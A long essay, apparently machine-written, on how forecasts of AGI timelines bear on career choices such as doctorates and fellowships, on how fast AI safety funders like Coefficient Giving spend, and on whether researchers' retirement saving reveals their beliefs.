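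Switching plans has its own drawbacks. *Enough about AI timelines* describes people who abandon projects that would peak around 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with a worse project. They tend to forget that most projects do some good before they are finished.

### The case for a doctorate

A doctorate takes longer than a master's and needs a stronger justification. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, recommends one for people who want to become research leads. Research leads come up with ideas, choose the best ones and decide how to respond to the results, skills that take about five years to learn. The piece, which mainly gives Adam Gleave's views, concedes that a PhD looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years, and much better if it is ten years away.

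By the formula above, someone who trains for five years with no useful output would have to more than double their yearly impact to achieve more within ten years than if they had started work immediately. Over fifteen years, a gain of more than 50% would be enough.

Gleave thinks the main benefit of a doctorate is a good mentor. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced researcher can often tell in a meeting whether it is promising, so a student with a good supervisor gets feedback every week instead of twice a year. Students also get more freedom than most companies or nonprofits allow junior staff, and several years of funding, which gives them enough time to try two or more ambitious ideas. People who want to be engineers, managers or communicators would do better in a job.

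Doctoral students also produce research, so treating a doctorate purely as a delay overstates its drawbacks. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), by a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, compares a doctorate to an entry-level research job, though students in American programmes may spend the first year or two mostly in classes.

The adviser still estimated the harm of a pure six-year delay, using forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus. The forecasts put the chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029 at 41%, and the chance that it had already arrived, by the question's criteria, at 9%. A career that started six years late would therefore keep 41/91, or 45%, of its value, and the delay would be worthwhile if it made the person about 2.2 times as effective. This estimate favours the doctorate too much in one respect, because it ignores the six years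 of work the student misses even if AGI comes later.

Under Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution, the same method gives a six-year doctorate starting in January 2027 a 37% chance of finishing in time, so the bar is about 2.7. The two forecasts define AGI differently, but the bar has not risen much compared with the difference a supervisor can make. The adviser mainly argued that personal fit matters more than timelines. One reader replied, correctly, that shorter timelines should still raise the level of fit a person needs before starting.

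### The case against, and what academia is for

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who left a German programme, argues that academics work too far from where AI is being developed. Company researchers quickly learn which safety problems are urgent and can apply their solutions. Academics may spend years on a problem that turns out not to matter, with little computing power and no access to the inner workings of the best models. A doctorate also commits people for three to seven years, and the stress can damage their health.

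If AGI comes early, limited access to computing power is a serious drawback for the student, who will spend the decisive years writing papers about smaller models while other people test and deploy the most important ones. But the author told a commenter that computing power was only a "medium-sized" obstacle, because academics can build benchmarks, attack models to find their weaknesses and study how small models work.

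The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think doctoral students can develop good research judgement, a bad supervisor can ruin the experience, and many AI safety jobs don't need the degree. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* points out that the leads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. Gleave and colleagues reply in effect that most research leads in industry labs do have doctorates. Neither observation shows how much the training helps, because universities admit people who were already likely to do well, as Gleave acknowledged in a comment.

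A PhD student who is willing to leave early bets only a year or two on AGI arriving late, and can move to a company if AGI begins to look close, though many students find quitting harder than they expected. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by a former student who had decided beforehand to reconsider after a while, and quit. It also notes that if a safety researcher turns down a job at a safety organisation, another safety researcher will usually fill it, whereas a doctoral place they turn down might go to someone with no interest in safety.

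An academic post is a bigger bet on AGI arriving late. Professors can train dozens of students while doing their own research, and work on basic questions that may take a decade to become useful. In his essay for Forethought, Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe around 2016 and not knowing what he meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want to hire them. If AGI had come in 2019, Dafoe's effort would have achieved very little.

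Levin distinguishes getting a degree from doing research aimed at late AGI. A master's graduate can apply the training to whatever the world looks like in 2035, but research done now on the problems of 2035 may turn out to be the wrong work because of what Ord called nearsightedness. By this reasoning, if AGI arrives late, the best academic work either trains people or studies questions that don't depend on the details of current models.

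### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours has built short timelines into its strategy. In March 2025 it announced, in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025), that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to AGI, while keeping its older material online. Its staff thought it plausible that frontier AI companies would build AGI by 2030, meaning AI that performs as well as at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Most of the forecasts above use a harder standard.

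The change drew objections on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. In *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a self-described newcomer acknowledged that the shift might be justified but complained that 80,000 Hours had not been open about it or asked for input. The newcomer put the share of new material about AGI at roughly 80%.

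A commenter called untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to say publicly what would make it change back, such as AI investment falling below a set amount or models failing a set benchmark by 2030. This would be a useful safeguard, because an organisation that has hired staff and attracted readers on the basis of short timelines may be slow to notice if they turn out wrong. When a critic raised the fear that people absorbed in one cause would lose sight of the wider goal, Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours agreed that there were some worrying signs, and thought it would be hard to stay open-minded while pursuing one aim with enough focus.

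Its 2026 advice is less drastic than the new strategy might suggest. Todd plans around three scenarios: AGI by about 2030, automated AI research arriving only in the early 2030s, and a plateau that could last decades. He thinks most people should not act as if only the next three years matter. Qureshi (2026) sets out his plan for moving into AI risk work within months: read the essential material, take a short course, ask people at target organisations what they need, and complete a project to show employers. The plan takes so little time that it makes sense on almost any timeline.

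Todd also said in the 80,000 Hours interview that he almost wishes he had followed the advice he gave around 2016 to start working on AI. Many of the people who did follow it now hold senior positions. But they had a decade to get there, and today's graduates may not have that long. Successful people are also easier to remember than those who tried and left.

### What graduates of training programmes do

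Short fellowships have become a common alternative to a degree. MATS, which places fellows with experienced mentors, lasts twelve weeks. If it made someone 20% more effective, then by the formula they would make up for the time spent about 1.4 years after starting, so even people who expect AGI in 2028 could reasonably apply.

In an advertisement for its ninth cohort, MATS said that 80% of its alumni who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. An earlier MATS alumni report found that 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those in that group who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer.

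MATS (2026) analysed a later survey of 123 alumni. Its breakdown by cohort implies that about 95% of respondents work at AI safety organisations and about 81% at frontier AI companies. Either these categories overlap heavily or the responses were miscoded. The written summary gives a lower range, 50–80% or more, for the share at AI safety organisations. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond.

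Even an accurate figure would not show how much the fellowship helped. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 cohort, and applicants strong enough to be accepted might well have found safety jobs anyway.

Alumni most often credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills (32 people), but 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A reference can get a fellow a job within weeks, which is valuable if time is short, but the fellow may just displace another applicant. In its review of field-building careers, 80,000 Hours argues that the gap between the best and second-best candidates is often large, in which case helping the best one get the job still does a lot of good.

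BlueDot Impact's courses have reached more than 7,000 people, about one in seven of whom now works full-time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made those people about 10% more likely to join the field, which would be equivalent to nearly 100 careers from a team of seven. Comparing course participants with similar people who never took a course could test that assumption.

### Learning research while AI learns it too

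All these calculations assume that what people learn in 2027 will still be useful in 2035. AI that does research could make that knowledge obsolete sooner. In Levin's example, suppose that by the end of 2032 AI can do everything the degree taught. The student then gains only 0.4 × 25 = 10 points from the degree and loses 15, so it isn't worth taking even if early work counts no more than later work. Now suppose AI instead makes trained judgement more valuable, so that the gain rises to 80% and lasts until 2036. The student then gains 36 points, and the degree is worth taking unless work before 2029 counts for more than 2.4 times as much as later work.

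In *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste*, Fore (2026) reports that Jad Tarifi, a former AI leader at Google, thinks students who start a PhD now are "throwing away" years. Tarifi has founded an AI company, so he has some interest in people believing this. The more moderate *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?* warns that a large model may solve a student's research problem halfway through the degree, and recommends topics that are likely to last, such as evaluation, data and safety.

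Todd expects most jobs to become more productive and better paid while AI can do only part of the work, then to decline once it can do everything. His example, in Qureshi's summary, is the cash machine, which halved the staff each bank branch needed. This made branches cheaper to open, and the total number of tellers rose for twenty years before online banking reduced it.

Research may follow the same course. Junior researchers spend much of their time writing code and running experiments, which AI can increasingly do. A research lead who can direct AI agents could test far more ideas, so the judgement that Gleave wants students to develop should become more valuable as long as AI's judgement is worse. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI will overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right,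 humans will lose their advantage in judgement years before a new doctoral student graduates. If the experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute are closer to the truth, that advantage could last for most of a career.

Students may also find it harder to develop judgement. Gleave and colleagues say people learn it by working on many projects and seeing which ideas fail. AI could speed this up by making experiments cheaper, but it also gives employers less reason to hire beginners. If companies stop paying people to learn, universities may become one of the few places that still do.

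The field still trains mostly researchers. 80,000 Hours thinks the social and entrepreneurial skills that field-builders develop are hard to automate, yet it expects about 87% of the fellows that organisations train in 2026 to be on research tracks. One round of a policy fellowship at IAPS, an AI policy institute, drew thousands of applications, while only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run the fellowship.

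## How do timelines change what philanthropists fund and how fast they spend?

Donors pay for many of the jobs and fellowships open to newcomers, and most of the philanthropic money in AI safety passes through one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of publicly available figures and guesses, attributes to Coefficient Giving about $400 million of the roughly $550 million that the funders it lists gave in 2025. The grantmaker mainly advises Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving has published its reasoning about AI since 2016, so outsiders can compare its forecasts with its spending.

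### A 10% chance within twenty years

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky argued that Open Philanthropy should make AI a major priority. He defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more. He also thought it could easily be more than a century away.

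Karnofsky thought 20 years was an urgent timeline for a philanthropist, because philanthropy often works by supporting organisations and fields while they slowly grow. If the chance of transformative AI within 20 years had been negligible, he would still have funded work on it, but with lower priority. The 10% estimate also weakened one of his earlier doubts. He had expected future AI to differ so much from the AI of the day that early technical research would be useless, but this was less likely if transformative AI came soon. At first he committed mostly senior staff time, since he wasn't sure there were any large grants worth making.

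His colleague Ajeya Cotra then spent much longer on the forecast. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative model, which Cotra defined as one that would make the world economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25. The podcast host Daniel Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, had Cotra explain the method:

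1. Estimate the computing power of the human brain. Cotra's central figure was about 10^15 operations per second.
2. Assume that a transformative model would have to be about ten times larger, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones.
3. Extrapolate from existing models how much computation it would take to train one that size.
4. Work out when that much computation will be affordable.

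The estimates in step 3 spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, the model gave a 10% chance by 2031 and a median of 2052.

Cotra told Filan that the most important question for Open Philanthropy was whether there was a good case for a "tens of percent" chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. If there was, AI would get more money relative to other causes, and grants could be more specific because the near future is easier to predict. If transformative AI was instead 40 to 80 years away, Open Philanthropy would have been more interested in working with high-school students, gaining influence in political parties and teaching the public to reason better. It would also have talked less about AI, since the people to reach would have been the parents of future AI researchers.

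Cotra's report did not change Open Philanthropy's direction, because the organisation's staff were already betting on the 10-to-20-year case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accuses Open Philanthropy of relying on the median instead in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). He says its staff told him the report represented the views that would decide MIRI's chances of a grant. He does not accept the 10% estimate as a defence, and compares it to that of an expert on a sinking ship who tells the passengers there is a 10% chance of trouble next week.

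A researcher who had worked at a university centre funded by Open Philanthropy replied that the funder's median timeline had indeed been about 30 years, but that this made little difference to technical grants, because people nearly always prefer to work on scenarios where AGI arrives early, which are easier to influence. One Open Philanthropy staff member had even refused to tell the researcher their own timeline, for fear that grantees would adapt their work to it. This is a good answer about which technical projects Open Philanthropy chose, but a weaker one about how much it spent, because someone who gave early AGI a 50% chance instead of 10% would have had reason to spend far more in 2020. But the researcher did not recall many projects being ready for funding then, so a bigger budget might have been hard to use.

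### Spend now or invest?

If a donor invests $100 million instead of spending it this year, it might grow at 5% a year after inflation. If grants take two years to have an effect and AGI arrives in year 20, the donor can wait until year 18 to spend the money, when it will have grown to $241 million. If AGI arrives in year 5, the donor has to spend it by year 3 for the grants to have an effect before then, and it will have grown to only $116 million.

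Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a donor has to compare the return from investing the money with the risk of spending it too late. Suppose the return is 5% a year, the chance that AGI arrives in the coming year is h, and money is useless afterwards. Waiting a year then multiplies the expected value of the money by 1.05 × (1 − h), so waiting is better than spending now only if h is below about 4.8%. If h stays the same every year, that threshold corresponds to a median arrival time of about 14 years.

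In early 2026, Kokotajlo forecast a 28% chance of AGI by January 2029, or about 10% a year, so a donor who accepts his forecast should spend now. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, or roughly 2% a year, which favours investing. The choice also depends on the return, since a donor whose AI company shares are growing 20% a year should keep them unless the annual chance of AGI is above 17%.

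This calculation leaves out the possibility that money will still be useful after AGI arrives, for example to pay for AI systems that do safety research. That possibility is part of why Forethought thinks funders have the most leverage on medium timelines. The calculation also leaves out other donors, whose giving affects how much good a grant does. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024), Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the organisation assumes logarithmic returns by default, so if other donors double a field's funding, an extra dollar does half as much good. A donor who expects that doubling within two years would do more good by giving first, since two years of interest at 5% adds only about 10%. But Berger also estimated that the set of grants good enough to fund had been growing by about 50% a year. If that continued, the set would more than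 double in two years and cancel out the effect of the new money.

In practice, Open Philanthropy budgeted more simply. Karnofsky (2023), in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, described calculating what it could spend each year if the money for reducing existential risks had to last 20 to 50 years. With a 5% return, a donor can spend about 8% of the original sum every year for 20 years, or 5.5% for 50 years. Karnofsky remarked that these rates are not very different. Over five years, however, the rate is 23%. A donor who moves from a 50-year plan to a 20-year one should raise spending by less than half, but one who moves from 20 years to five should nearly triple it.

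In March 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) called it a "central (and open) question" whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster now that timelines seemed to be getting shorter.

### Over a billion dollars in 2026

Coefficient Giving has since sped up its spending a great deal. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, gives the latest figures in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives those for technical research alone and for total giving.

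| Grants committed | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research | $46 million | $157 million | not published |
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building together | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion (on track) |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million (part of the year) |
| All causes | not published | over $1 billion | not published |

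The second row does not mention AI policy grants, so it probably understates the total for AI. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in that category, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Oehlsen gives two reasons for the urgency. First, many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and Oehlsen's own timelines have shortened. Second, Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them. Oehlsen argues that money organisations receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. The second reason would hold even if AGI were decades away.

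Only one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams plans specifically for transformative AI arriving early. Claire Zabel, who ran its field-building grants from 2018 to 2024, started the team in 2025 to find and launch projects that would be especially useful if transformative AI comes within a few years. The other teams each cover a subject, such as technical research, and hedge across possible arrival dates. Oehlsen thinks most of what they fund would also be worth doing if timelines are long.

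Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time, not money. A hiring post by its staff, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance in the next several years but depend on a tiny number of advisers to find and check projects. Coefficient Giving has reason to stress the shortage in a job advertisement, but it has also changed its procedures in ways that fit the claim. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

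Grants have also become larger, which saves staff time per dollar. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants over $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest for AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

### What gains and loses value when AGI is near

Grants that take a long time to produce results are worth less if timelines are short. Suppose a programme introduces teenagers to AI safety in January 2027 and needs ten years to turn any of them into researchers. The chance that it does so before AGI arrives is 24% by Kokotajlo's numbers and over 80% by the expert panel's. If a grant instead lets an existing team expand and produce results by January 2029, the chance that those results come before AGI is 72% even by Kokotajlo's numbers.

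New academic centres, like student outreach, are slow to produce results, because a university has to appoint staff and admit doctoral students before much research appears. Small experimental programmes are slow too. Open Philanthropy's first grant to the programme that became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when some Stanford students ran it as a side project. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 fellows, and many of its alumni work on safety teams at companies and government institutes. Much of the grant's benefit came five or more years later, so a donor who expected AGI in 2024 would have had little reason to make it.

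Established teams gain because they can use money quickly, for computing power or for salaries that compete with those at AI companies. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three, more than double what it got in the previous four years. Policy work also gains because, as Cotra told Filan, if AGI is near, funders already know roughly which companies and officials matter. Coefficient Giving recently hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

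Small, quick grants also benefit. BlueDot Impact started making them in 2026 and expects to give about $4 million in the first year. The online platform Manifund can pay out within days.

However, a grant's type is only a rough guide to how soon it produces results. Field-building as a whole has not shrunk. Kairos, which trains people for AI safety work, has grown from three staff in January 2026 to 12 and hopes to reach 18. It planned six workshops between June and November, each for about 30 people. A workshop for people nearly ready to start a job can produce results within months, unlike a club for teenagers. Similarly, Tsimerman's institute is a new research centre, but it aims to recruit mathematicians already at the top of their field.

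Coefficient Giving's totals suggest that its funding shifted toward technical research in 2025. If the table's second row includes all the technical grants in the first, funding for technical research grew 3.4-fold that year, while combined funding for security and field-building grew 1.6-fold, from $122 million to $194 million. Field-building's share of the money may have fallen, but the amount it received probably did not.

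Short timelines can also be an argument for funding slow work. In an interview with Wiblin, Cotra discussed the AI companies' plan to use early transformative AI to solve the safety problems it creates. If that works, AI could do much of the quick work during this "crunch time", so people should spend the time before it on work that can't be rushed. A donor who agrees would still avoid the ten-year teenage programme, but might favour a three-year project over a one-year one.

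### Do short timelines bring in more money?

Shorter timelines are not enough on their own to raise spending. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra brought her median forecast forward by about ten years, to 2040, and ChatGPT came out at the end of November. Yet Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for reducing existential risks that same month.

Open Philanthropy introduced the pause because less money was available. Its available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's shares fell. Then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, ending the Future Fund, a large donor to AI safety that had offered prizes for changing its mind about AI timelines. Open Philanthropy lifted the pause early in 2023 but set a higher standard for grants, which only about 55% of its spending in these areas over the previous 18 months would have met. Karnofsky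 still expected total spending to stay level or rise, because there were more good projects to fund.

Open Philanthropy decided to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. Berger said that rapid progress had led him to expect more transformative effects from AI, but he also gave reasons unrelated to timelines. The Future Fund's disappearance had left good projects without a donor. The fall in Open Philanthropy's assets had also weakened the case for global health grants more than for catastrophic risk grants, because many of the former were only just good enough to fund.

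Staffing also affected how fast funders spent. Between 2019 and 2022, Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold while the staff who made them only doubled, so spending can grow faster than staff for a while. But Berger thought Open Philanthropy had missed opportunities because it was short of staff, and in 2023 it expanded the team more than the spending. In 2024, its total staff grew from just over 100 to nearly 150, but it still failed to find a senior outsider to run technical AI safety grants. Berger later judged that year's technical safety spending "too slow". He blamed difficulty hiring, disappointing results from earlier grants, and his organisation's slowness to see that better AI models had made safety research more productive.

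Better models, rather than shorter timelines, may explain why technical grants tripled in 2025, because they let researchers run experiments on dangers that they could previously only theorise about. A donor who thought AGI was 30 years away could have given more for this reason, so the increase is weaker evidence about timelines than it looks.

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants grew 2.2-fold from 2024 to 2025, and its AI grants grew 2.1-fold. Biosecurity grants more than doubled again in the first part of 2026, and spending on global health and farm animals is also growing significantly. Much of the growth in AI grants may therefore be part of a general expansion. Biosecurity is an imperfect comparison, though, because it started from a much smaller base and part of its urgency comes from the fear that AI will help people make biological weapons.

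Other funders' figures also suggest that wealth matters. *AI safety funder bulletin* implies that total giving will rise from about $550 million in 2025 to $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for $250 million of that, up from nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019 out of concern about AI, expects to give about $30 million, slightly less than in 2025. (Tallinn is also helping to finance a new $20 million fund, so he may be giving more overall.)

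The best evidence that timelines affect spending comes from 2026. In his March letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028. He also wrote that Good Ventures was already eager to give faster. About six months later, Coefficient Giving was on track to nearly triple its AI grants.

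The donors' willingness to give can't explain that change, since Berger had already taken it into account. Hiring probably explains only part of it, because Coefficient Giving planned to add about 70 people across all its causes in 2026 and still says it is short of grantmakers. But it also cut steps from its grant approval process that spring, and Oehlsen cites shorter timelines as one reason for the hurry. The belief that AGI is near can therefore increase spending, even if no donor gets richer, by leading grantmakers to spend less time checking each grant.

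## Do AI safety researchers live and work as if they believed their timelines?

Grantmakers who hurry because AGI seems close are spending donors' money, so what people do with their own savings, homes and families might be better evidence of what they believe. Outsiders sometimes wonder whether researchers who warn about imminent AGI believe it themselves. The usual example is pensions, since someone who expects an unrecognisable world by 2035 would seem to have little reason to save for 2055.

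### What the test needs

Economists use the term revealed preference for what a person's choices, rather than their statements, imply about their beliefs and values. To infer a belief this way, we need a choice that required giving something up and that a believer would make but a non-believer wouldn't. We also have to rule out other explanations, such as habit, a tax break or a wish for publicity.

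In *The economics of faith* (2016), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues came close to meeting all these conditions. They studied a religious group whose members expected the world to end on 21 May 2011, and offered them prizes of various sizes payable before or after that date. No later prize, however large, should tempt someone who is certain the world will end before it is paid. The members' choices changed little with the size of the prizes, and suggested that their beliefs, though mistaken, were sincere and extreme.

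The same experiment would work badly for AGI, because hardly anyone is certain of the date. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gives a 28% chance of AGI by January 2029. Even if money became useless when AGI arrived, someone who accepted that forecast should wait two years for any prize more than 39% larger (1/0.72 = 1.39). That is a return of about 18% a year, less than many people pay on a credit card. An impatient person with no opinion about AI might also turn down the later prize.

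There is some evidence that people who expect a shorter future invest less in it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish collected several examples for a 2023 essay on AI timelines and interest rates. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, people who had been too pessimistic about how long they would live invested more in farming and livestock once researchers corrected them. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But all these people were thinking about their own deaths in an otherwise normal world. Someone who expects AGI may think they will die young, become rich or lose their job, and would plan differently for each.

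### How much should a believer save?

*How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that people estimate the probability that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire, and save that fraction of what they would otherwise have saved. The reasoning is that transformative AI will probably either kill everyone or make everyone rich, and savings are useless in both cases.

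The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives about a 60% chance that AGI won't have arrived by 2050, so someone who trusts the panel and plans to retire that year should save about 60% of the normal amount. Kokotajlo puts only 24% on AGI arriving after January 2037, so someone with the same retirement date who trusts him should still save something, but at most 24% of the normal amount. Both forecasts are about AGI, which may come earlier or later than transformative AI.

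The post's author suspects that the right amount is somewhat higher than the rule implies, and a standard economic model of saving agrees. Let q be the probability that savings will matter, and let σ measure how strongly a person dislikes having a much lower standard of living at one time than at another. If savings are a small part of income, then

saving / normal saving ≈ q^(1/σ)

With σ = 1 this is the forum rule. But many people would find poverty in old age much worse than a slightly tighter budget now, which means a higher σ. With σ = 2, someone who trusts Kokotajlo should save about half the normal amount, and someone who trusts the panel a little over three-quarters. An outsider looking at their bank statements could easily miss the difference, because people's savings vary far more than that for other reasons.

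Money may also still matter after AGI arrives. The forum post mentions futures without a generous basic income, and makes an exception to its rule for people who expect AI to take their jobs soon, because they may need savings to live on. One commenter, an undergraduate, planned to buy shares in AI companies and expected "thousandfold returns" if AGI came early. Returns that high make each pound saved more useful, but they also mean that a small amount of savings would be enough. In the model above, a higher return reduces saving whenever σ is greater than 1.

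Retirement account rules weaken the test further. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024), Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who works on pandemic detection, argues that Americans who expect drastic change should usually still use retirement accounts, because the money is easier to withdraw than people assume. Savers can move a Roth 401(k), an employer's plan funded from taxed income, into an individual account and then withdraw what they paid in without tax or penalty. After five years, they can also withdraw the gains in certain ways, such as through a series of equal payments. Retirement accounts also offer some protection in bankruptcy, and college aid offices and welfare agencies often ignore them when assessing need.

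Some employers match what staff pay into their retirement accounts. With a full match, a dollar immediately becomes two, and a 10% penalty for early withdrawal takes only 20 cents of that. Someone who expected AGI in 2030 could still contribute just to get the match.

So stopping saving for retirement is much stronger evidence that someone sincerely expects AGI soon than continuing to save is evidence that they don't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of people who sincerely expect AGI soon stop saving because of it, and that 2% of people who only claim to expect it stop for some other reason. If we initially think a person is equally likely to be sincere or not, learning that they have stopped saving raises the probability that they are sincere from 50% to 91%. Learning that they still save lowers it only to 45%.

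### People who have stopped, and people who haven't

The best-known person to have stopped saving for retirement is Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he does not save for retirement and thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left. The untouched Google account in the headline is weak evidence, because Soares left Google in 2014 and Americans can't pay into a former employer's plan. The stronger evidence is that he isn't saving anywhere else. He campaigns for governments to stop companies building superintelligence, so telling interviewers about it helps his cause, but he probably wouldn't go ten years without saving just for publicity.

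In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, published in The Atlantic, Wong (2025) had already reported Soares's decision and heard similar reasoning from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Jacob Coxon may have sacrificed more than either of them, since he gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned in September 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

Kaufman's own finances are the best documented. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), he explains that he and his wife, Julia, gave away 81% of their 2025 income because they think the next few years are critical for AI. To do so, they took about $6,400 a month out of their ordinary savings. In the same year, they paid about $4,300 a month into retirement accounts, the most they could. The donations and the retirement saving suggest opposite beliefs about whether AGI is coming soon, so looking at only one of them would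 be misleading.

Kaufman now plans to stop the pension contributions too. He sees roughly three possible futures: things go very badly, things go so well that nobody needs savings, or AI turns out not to matter much. Savings would improve his life only in the last, which he thinks is becoming unlikely. He puts the chance that the world will have changed substantially by 2028 at about 55%, made up of 10% for disaster, 10% for a very good outcome and 35% for something strange in between.

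There are other explanations for some of this. The couple had given away half their income since 2014, long before they thought AGI was close, so only the rise from 50% to 81% could be due to shorter timelines. They increased their giving partly to help build organisations that can use the money newly rich AI investors will soon give. Their risk is also limited. If they paid off their mortgage, they would still have about $1 million and rent from tenants, and their net worth rose 18% after inflation in the year they gave so much away. A junior researcher with the same beliefs and no savings couldn't copy them as safely.

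In a story from London, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, a man who works on policy recalls an AI alignment researcher telling him at a party in 2022 that none of his colleagues paid more than the minimum into their pensions, because they doubted they would need them. This is one person's memory of what another said about his colleagues. British employers also enrol most staff in a pension automatically, often at the legal minimum, so minimum contributions don't distinguish people who expected the end of the world from people who had never thought about their pensions. Several readers replied that they did pay into their pensions, and one joked that people working to prevent catastrophe could think of the money as a performance bonus. Another reader, in Australia, regretted all his contributions.

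Annapurna (2026) posted *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* on the forum LessWrong on 18 November 2026, after the recent wave of forecasts of earlier AGI. The first two replies opposed stopping. One commenter wrote that someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, and said the prospect of upheaval had made him more careful with money.

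People also stopped saving for the future during the Cold War. Nielsen (2026), in *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner*, quotes the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. As young analysts at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, Ellsberg and his colleague Alain Enthoven had access to secret estimates of Soviet strength. They turned down a very generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect it. Ellsberg lived to 92. His choice is good evidence that he believed what he said, but the belief rested partly on intelligence about a Soviet lead in missiles that did not exist. (His survival alone does not prove him wrong, since anyone who put the chance of nuclear war at 60% should have expected to escape it 40% of the time.)

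These are all anecdotes, and the press is more likely to report on a researcher who has stopped saving than on one with an ordinary pension. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI safety staff systematically about their savings, mortgages or family plans. A useful survey would record how likely each person thinks AGI is to arrive before they retire, and compare how much they save with how much people of the same age and income save in other fields.

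### Children, homes and moving abroad

Outside pensions, it is harder to say what someone who believes their timelines should do. In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a LessWrong discussion from about 2022, a young doctor in India wrote that he would more likely than not be dead by his forties. He still planned to marry and have children, because he thought a short life could be worth living. Someone else with the same forecast might decide against children to spare them an early death, so an observer could not infer a person's forecast from whether they had children.

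The doctor also wanted to emigrate and become a citizen of a rich country within seven years, in case AI took most jobs years before anything more dramatic happened and only rich countries could afford to support the unemployed. He considered this slower future less likely, but it was the one in which he thought moving would help. He expected superintelligence to either solve everything or kill everyone wherever they lived.

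If nothing people do for themselves will matter once AGI arrives, it is sensible for them to make their private plans for the futures in which it is late or slow. This is a serious problem for any test that judges what researchers believe by how they live. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of AGI by 2033 and reasons this way may buy a house, train for a stable profession and pay into a pension, just like someone who has never heard of AGI.

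Kaufman avoids expensive work on his house because he doesn't want to lock money up in it. But other people who expect AGI soon like 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which let them spend money now and repay most of it after they think money will have stopped mattering. Kaufman also says he wouldn't leave Boston for somewhere safer, partly because he can do his work best there and partly because he likes it.

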